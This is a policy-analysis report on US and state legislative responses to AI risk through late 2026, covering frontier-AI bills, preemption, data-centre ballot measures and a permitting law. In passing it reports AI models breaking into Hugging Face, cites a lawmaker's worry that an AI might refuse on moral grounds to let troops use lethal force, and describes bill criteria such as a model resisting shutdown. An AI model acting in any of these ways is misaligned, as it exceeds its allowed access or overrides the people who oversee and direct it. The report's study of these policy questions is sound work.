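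Legislators tend to emphasize AI dangers that fit what voters already think their party is good at. For example, according to JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026*, both parties complain about political bias in AI, but Republicans such as Senator Marsha Blackburn object to what chatbots say about conservatives, while Democrats object to Trump's campaign against "woke" AI. The best evidence for this explanation is the parliamentary study, which found the same pattern across many countries with different committees and voters.

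**Expertise and background.** Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, used neural networks in particle physics in the 1990s. Ted Lieu of California has a computer science degree, and Don Beyer of Virginia enrolled in a machine learning master's programme in his seventies. All three worry about AI safety, and *What Washington Says About AGI* concludes from this that people who know the technology fear it. Three Democrats are too few to support that conclusion, and Beyer may have enrolled because he was already worried.

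What members know about other subjects can also shape what they notice about AI. At a House roundtable in April 2026, James Walkinshaw, a Democrat from the Virginia suburbs of Washington, worried about federal employees putting sensitive data into chatbots. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican and former Navy SEAL, worried that an AI system might refuse on moral grounds to let American troops use lethal force (Office of Representative Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026)). McGuire's worry partly fits the takeover frame because the system would disobey people, but it would do so to prevent deaths.

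Three senators show how these reasons combine. Bernie Sanders leads the minority on the committee responsible for labour and has spent his career attacking the very rich, so the issue of job loss caused by technology "oligarchs" suits both his post and his reputation. He also takes AI takeover seriously. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who is investigating the Hugging Face attack, also wants restraint but argues for it by appealing to patriotism and human nature, saying that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, as arguing that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules.

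Hawley and Cruz belong to the same party, so party alone can't explain why they chose differently. Stable characteristics also can't explain a sudden change. Cruz's committee, party and state were the same as before when Coxon's warning alarmed him in September 2026.

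## How attention turns into law, and when it does not

Senator Ted Cruz's alarm in September 2026 did not lead to a safety law. AI takeover had been in the headlines for weeks, but Congress left for the midterm elections without passing any rules for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The AI-related law it did pass, which President Trump signed on 3 December, was about building permits and electricity costs. Attention can put a danger on the policy agenda, the list of issues officials are working on, but a law also needs a written proposal and the consent of everyone who can block it.

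### Bletchley and Biden's executive order

Governments were paying attention to the risk of AI takeover in the autumn of 2023, a few months after leading AI researchers signed the statement on extinction. On 1 and 2 November, Britain hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The declaration contained no binding rules, which helps explain why both the United States and China signed it.

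Two days before the summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI. It required companies to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and to share their safety test results. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence. Other groundwork was already in place. Seven companies had promised the White House in July that they would test their models, and the federal standards agency NIST had published a guide to managing AI risks in January. The order also covered discrimination, privacy and workers, so it responded to more than the fear of takeover.

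Congress did not vote on the order and could not easily block it, but the next president could also revoke it without Congress. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal it, and Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He would have needed both chambers to repeal a law. Senate Democrats had set up a working group in 2023 and invited technology executives to discuss legislation. Three years later, WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* quoted John Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, on the result: "There's a perception that we haven't done anything."

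The AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration founded at the time of the summit, outlasted the order. The Trump administration kept it under a new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Downs expected offices to survive in this way after a peak of attention, but the reports that prompted Senator Budd's letter in June 2026 suggest that this one had lost some of its freedom to publish.

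### California, New York and Illinois

California came close to a much stricter rule in 2024. Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take precautions against catastrophes, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire independent auditors. The state attorney general could have sued them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, as did several of California's Democrats in Congress. The legislature passed it anyway, at a time when AI extinction risk had largely dropped out of the news.

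Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models would give people a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics to recommend a better approach.

Wiener used their report in his next bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. It requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. A violation can cost up to $1 million. The law imposes no general duty to prevent a catastrophe and does not require audits, so a company can mostly comply by publishing a modest plan and following it.

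New York's legislature passed its own bill, the RAISE Act by Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators took up the subject in SB 315, but a search found no reliable account of its status as of early December 2026, so this report does not treat it as a law.

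These laws came from years of work by Wiener and Bores on a specialised subject, with drafting help from campaign groups, rather than from a surge of public attention. California's legislature passed SB 53 in mid-September 2025, just before the smaller burst of takeover news that autumn. The attention of 2023 may have contributed by persuading people like them to start. If so, its effect took about two years to appear, and a study that compared each month's headlines with that month's laws would miss it.

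### The attempt to stop state laws

Opponents of these state laws sought preemption, a federal law or order that stops states from making or enforcing their own rules. They argued mainly that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies down in their competition with China.

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a huge budget bill, which passed the House 215 to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known the ban was in the bill and would have voted against it. In the Senate, Ted Cruz rewrote the ban as a condition for some federal broadband money, partly to satisfy the rules for budget bills. Forty state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors objected to the idea. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz but abandoned it because she thought it left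 children and musicians unprotected.

On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. The margin overstates how many senators disliked preemption, because once the compromise had collapsed, its supporters had little reason to be on the losing side, and even Cruz voted for removal. But supporters had controlled both chambers and had a text ready, and they still could not find a majority. The argument about China did not address the concerns of Republicans who worried about chatbots and children.

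That autumn, supporters tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill and failed again. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold broadband money from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week later. A year after the order, Congress still had not agreed whether federal rules should override state ones, according to AP.

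### No federal safety law in the autumn of 2026

*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by mid-September 2026, but members of Congress had not settled on one. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) reported in June that a leading House Democrat had undercut a bipartisan draft, and that the party was split between compromise and sweeping regulation.

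Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar made the most sweeping proposal, an immediate pause on advanced AI development and a permanent ban on superintelligence. It came on 3 September, the day OpenAI released its model Astra and five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* calls Sanders the first prominent American politician to propose such a ban, and notes that he announced it before releasing the full text.

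The bill's definition of superintelligence is unusual. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the criteria include the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission and to keep running when a person tries to shut the model down. The bill's practical effect depends mostly on whether a model has to meet one criterion or all of them. If one is enough, the bill might ban models that already exist, because companies already use AI to speed up their research and OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. If all are required, a developer could escape the ban by making sure its model fails one.

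Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a narrower bill for a "kill switch" that companies would control themselves. On 16 September he planned to ask for unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, quote him as saying that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the election. Both chambers were about to leave for the campaign, which left little time to pass any bill. Later that month News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) judged that Congress could plausibly pass only a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs before November.

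Trump did not want a safety law either. On 29 September he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord under which internal and external auditors would assess safety. Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing". Companies had made voluntary promises about outside testing to Biden in July 2023. After three years and two large bursts of attention to takeover, the federal government was again relying on voluntary commitments.

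### What voters decided about data centres

Voters used local ballot measures to limit data center development, which Congress had not done nationally. Mills reports that opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 local contests on 3 November. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) gives the same count from Ballotpedia, a website that tracks elections, and National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* confirmed it after all the votes had been counted.

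Other totals come from early or differently compiled lists. Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* reported 45 measures the morning after the election, when five places had not yet posted results. It relied on Redbud Consulting's tracker, *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), which was compiled in mid-October using its own definition of a data-centre question. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* cites another tracker that lists 46 measures. FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) says voters approved 44 restrictions, which cannot be right for that day if there were only 41 measures.

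The number 46 also appears in a count that covers more than election day. McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, includes six votes from earlier in the year and finds that 46 of 47 had gone against data centres by 13 November. Four more votes were due in December. The best figures are therefore 40 of 41 for election day and 46 of 47 for the year up to 13 November.

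A victory for opponents of data centres was not always a ban:

| What the measure proposed | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Passed |
| Partial ban, usually on large data centres | 12 | Passed |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Passed |
| Zoning rules, voter approval or financial guarantees | 5 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement against data centres | 2 | Passed |
| Non-binding statement in favour | 7 | Defeated |
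| Rezoning or another step towards construction | 6 | Defeated |
| Review of large developments in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Defeated, the industry's only win |

Only 25 of the 41 votes created a new binding limit. The five full bans on data centres were in California, Florida and Ohio, although the headline of The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) says that all ten states voted for a ban.

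The measures also do little to stop projects that already have permission. In Ohio, where voters decided more of them than in any other state, WVXU's *Here’s how every data center-related ballot measure fared in Ohio* (2026) expects most permitted projects to go ahead. Tom's Hardware reports that more than 300 earlier local bans had delayed just three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while companies expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. National Law Review suggests that owners of existing data centres could charge higher rents because competitors will find it harder to build. Campaigners in Ohio are collecting signatures for a ban on large data centres in the state constitution, which would matter much more than a ban in one town.

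### The permitting law

The Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA) is the only major federal law so far that deals with the public's complaints about data centres. The Senate passed it in November by 62 votes to 33, and the House passed it on 1 December by 249 to 176. Trump signed it two days later (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

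The law speeds up federal approval of power plants, pipelines, transmission lines and other projects, and limits when opponents can challenge them in court. It also requires data centres to pay for the new power generation and transmission they need, according to CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects*. A family in Ohio could therefore pay less towards a data centre's electricity, but the data centre or its gas plant could also be approved sooner if it needs federal approval. Senator Ed Markey called the bill a "greased-up slip n' slide" for data centres, according to Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026).

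Permitting reform was much older than the anger about electricity bills. In December 2025 the House had passed an earlier version, the SPEED Act, by 221 to 196. Heatmap's *The House Just Passed Permitting Reform. Now Comes the Hard Part* describes the bill's limits on environmental reviews and lawsuits, which would apply to data centres, oil wells and wind farms, but mentions no rule about who pays for electricity. The American Energy + AI Coalition (2025), an industry group, welcomed the bill because AI needed power quickly. The public's main contribution seems to have been the rule on costs, which legislators added to a law that energy companies already wanted.

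Most Democrats voted against BAAJA, including nearly four in five of those who voted in the House. Many wanted to wait until January, when their party would have majorities and could negotiate a better deal. According to KSL's *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews*, critics also complained that Congress was rushing the bill through after the election without public hearings. Oregon's two senators, who had also wanted to ban data centres on public lands, tried to force votes on a series of amendments, but Republicans blocked them. But 15 Democratic senators supported the bill, including their leader, Chuck Schumer, and Sheldon Whitehouse, who had helped write it and expected it to cut emissions.

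Trump presented the permitting reform law as a way to compete with China, according to One News Page's *Trump signs energy and infrastructure permitting reform bill at Interior Department* (2026). Labour unions supported it for the jobs, clean-energy companies for the transmission lines and gas companies for the pipelines, so legislators did not have to agree about the dangers of AI to vote for it.

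### Rival bills for the new Congress

Democrats will take over both chambers on 3 January 2027. By 1 December they had won at least 259 seats in the House to the Republicans' 173, and 56 in the Senate to 44, according to Lau and colleagues. Their members have very different ideas about frontier AI:

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main effect | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Jay Obernolte (Republican), Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Incident reports, independent audits, and emergency power to suspend a dangerous model | Introduced in June, with a rewrite under way |
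| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | A pause until a new safety agency exists, and a permanent ban on superintelligence | Introduced in September |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Ted Lieu (Democrat) | Companies must be able to shut systems down, and the government can order them to | Lieu plans to push for it |
| Human Control Over AI Act | Ro Khanna (Democrat) | No models that can improve themselves until safeguards exist, with criminal penalties | Planned |
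| AI Agent Accountability Act | Josh Hawley (Republican), Chris Murphy (Democrat) | Liability when AI agents hack someone | Proposed |

The bills differ on who should decide that a model is too dangerous. Under Kennedy's bill, companies would control the switch, while under Lieu's, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the Hawley–Murphy bill, courts would decide, but only after a model had caused damage. Sanders and Casar would have Congress decide in advance for every company.

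The FRONTIER Act probably has the best chance of passing because it has supporters in both parties and does not require anyone to define superintelligence. But Trahan is changing it. Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, so New York could still demand more. It would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Doing so would make the bill more attractive to House Democrats but leave it without a Republican author when it reached Trump.

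### The dispute over a special committee

Democrats have not decided who in Congress should write an AI law. Hickenlooper wants a select committee (a temporary panel for one subject) and wrote to both candidates for Senate leader about it. One of them, Chris Van Hollen, supported a joint committee of both chambers. Schumer, who beat Van Hollen on 1 December, has not said what he thinks.

Existing committees tend to treat AI as a small part of their own subjects, whereas a special panel might compare the dangers with each other. Other members have practical reasons to oppose a panel. Cruz said that taking the issue away from his committee and others made "no sense", and some of the Democrats who are about to lead House committees have lobbied against a panel there. Maria Cantwell, who has her own AI plan, is expected to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats’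 Committee Chairs Take Shape* (2026). Zoe Lofgren, who is likely to lead the House science committee, told FedScoop that AI was one of her priorities (*House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*).

Whether a congressional panel on AI would help pass a law depends more on its powers than on its name. Some select committees, including the House committee on China, can hold hearings but cannot send bills to the floor. An AI panel with the same limits would increase attention to AI without bringing a law much closer.

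More than 50 campaign groups asked Schumer and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, to choose committee leaders who refuse money from technology super PACs, want binding rules and oppose preempting stronger state laws, according to Bolden's *50+ Advocacy Groups Urge Schumer And Jeffries To Freeze Big Tech Allies*.

### The president's veto

Trump can veto any bill that the new Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every Democrat voted to override, they would still need about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so the Democrats would need four Republicans to join them.

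Four Republican senators seem within reach. Hawley and Kennedy have written AI safety bills, and Cruz said after the election that he hoped the parties could find common ground on catastrophic risk. Finding eleven who will defy their own president is much harder, so a federal safety law before January 2029 depends mostly on whether Trump will sign one. He signed BAAJA, which he could present as a victory for American energy. Owen Daniels of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology told AP that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with the legislative framework the White House published in March 2026, which asks Congress to protect children and keep electricity costs down, among other things.

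Democrats can also act without the president's signature. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) tracks the technology investigations that members have promised once they can issue subpoenas. An investigation can bring out documents that show what a company knew, but it cannot order the company to test its models. Democrats will also have 30 of the 50 governors and full control of six more state governments than before, so new state laws may well come before federal ones.

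### What each frame has produced

The most popular worry about AI has produced the least law:

| Frame | Instrument | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Retraining fund, commission on the future economy, tax on automation | Proposed in Congress |
| China | Export controls on chips | In force since 2022, stricter bills pending |
| China | Ban on state AI laws | Removed from the budget bill in 2025, then pursued by executive order |
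| Takeover | Biden's order on testing and reporting | Revoked in January 2025 |
| Takeover | California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 |
| Takeover | California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 |
| Takeover | New York's RAISE Act | Signed, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Takeover | Bletchley Declaration, White House accord | Voluntary |
| Takeover | FRONTIER Act, ban on superintelligence and similar bills | Not passed |
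| Electricity bills and local objections | BAAJA | Signed on 3 December 2026 |
| Electricity bills and local objections | Local ballot measures | 25 new binding limits on 3 November |

Sorting laws by frame takes some judgement. The two state laws cover catastrophic misuse as well as loss of control, and BAAJA belongs partly in the China row because of how Trump argued for it. The table leaves out state laws on narrower subjects, such as chatbots for children.

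Job loss worries more Americans than AI takeover does, but the job loss row contains only proposals, including a retraining fund proposed by Senator Mark Warner and a commission that he and the Republican Mike Rounds want to create. Kingdon's framework explains this fairly well. The public is paying attention to the problem, but legislators haven't agreed on a remedy, so they have nothing ready to pass when attention rises.

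Kingdon's framework passes a stricter test in the autumn of 2026. In early September an observer could already see a recognised problem, many competing bills and a hostile president. Kingdon would have predicted no law on takeover, and none passed. The observer could also see that permitting reform had passed the House once and had authors in both parties and Trump's support. It became law within three months. Its supporters had connected an old proposal to a new complaint, as Kingdon expects policy entrepreneurs to do.

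Kingdon's theory of three streams explains the fight over preemption less well. In June 2025 supporters of preemption had a text, a sympathetic president, majorities in both chambers and widespread worry about China after DeepSeek. Someone applying the theory would probably have expected the ban to pass. Political will may have been weaker than it looked, which would explain the failure, but the main evidence that it was weaker is that the ban failed.

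SB 53 is also hard to explain this way, because it passed without a burst of attention or an obvious policy window. A simpler rule explains most of these cases: a measure becomes law when nobody with the power to block it objects strongly enough. Newsom objected in 2024 but not in 2025, and Trump objected to safety rules but not to permits. This rule predicts whether a measure will pass better than public attention does, but Kingdon's emphasis on ready proposals is more useful for predicting what the law will contain.

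### Hasty law or a counterweight to industry

Some people fear that a frightened public will push politicians into bad laws. Sanders announced a ban on a technology before he had published a definition of it, and Congress rewrote major environmental laws in the weeks after an election. Newsom's veto is the best example of the benefits of waiting, at least for people who prefer SB 53 to the bill he vetoed. Experts had time to study the problem, and Newsom then signed SB 53.

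The record so far gives this fear limited support. More than three years after the statement on extinction, Congress has passed no safety law for frontier AI, so supporters of such a law have faced delay more often than haste. BAAJA was rushed at the end, but only after years of negotiation. Inattention can also produce hasty law. The bill containing the ten-year ban on state AI rules passed the House by one vote, and at least one member who voted for it did not know the ban was there. More publicity would probably have stopped the ban sooner.

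The opposite view is that only public attention is strong enough to counter the AI industry. The data-centre votes are the best evidence for it. Technology companies and their allies lost nearly everywhere, even though they outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1, according to an estimate by the group Data Center Resistance in Capital B's *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The results are certain, although the spending ratio is not, because the group is on one side of the dispute. More than half of the measures began with citizens' initiatives, which let residents bypass officials who might have listened to the companies.

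But "only" is too strong. Governors, attorneys general and advocates for children did much to oppose preemption in 2025, when few voters had heard of it. The campaigners and legislators behind SB 53 also succeeded without much public attention. Attention seems to work best when people can vote directly on a simple question, such as whether to allow a building. It does less to offset companies' influence when the question is how an auditor should test a model, because few voters will follow the answer and companies employ people who do.

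BAAJA will soon provide an example. Crowell & Moring reports that the bill directs the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to set up the protections for household electricity bills. The commission must decide which costs a data centre causes and how to divide them. Utilities and technology companies will send lawyers and economists to argue over each detail, long after most people who voted against data centres in November have stopped reading about them.
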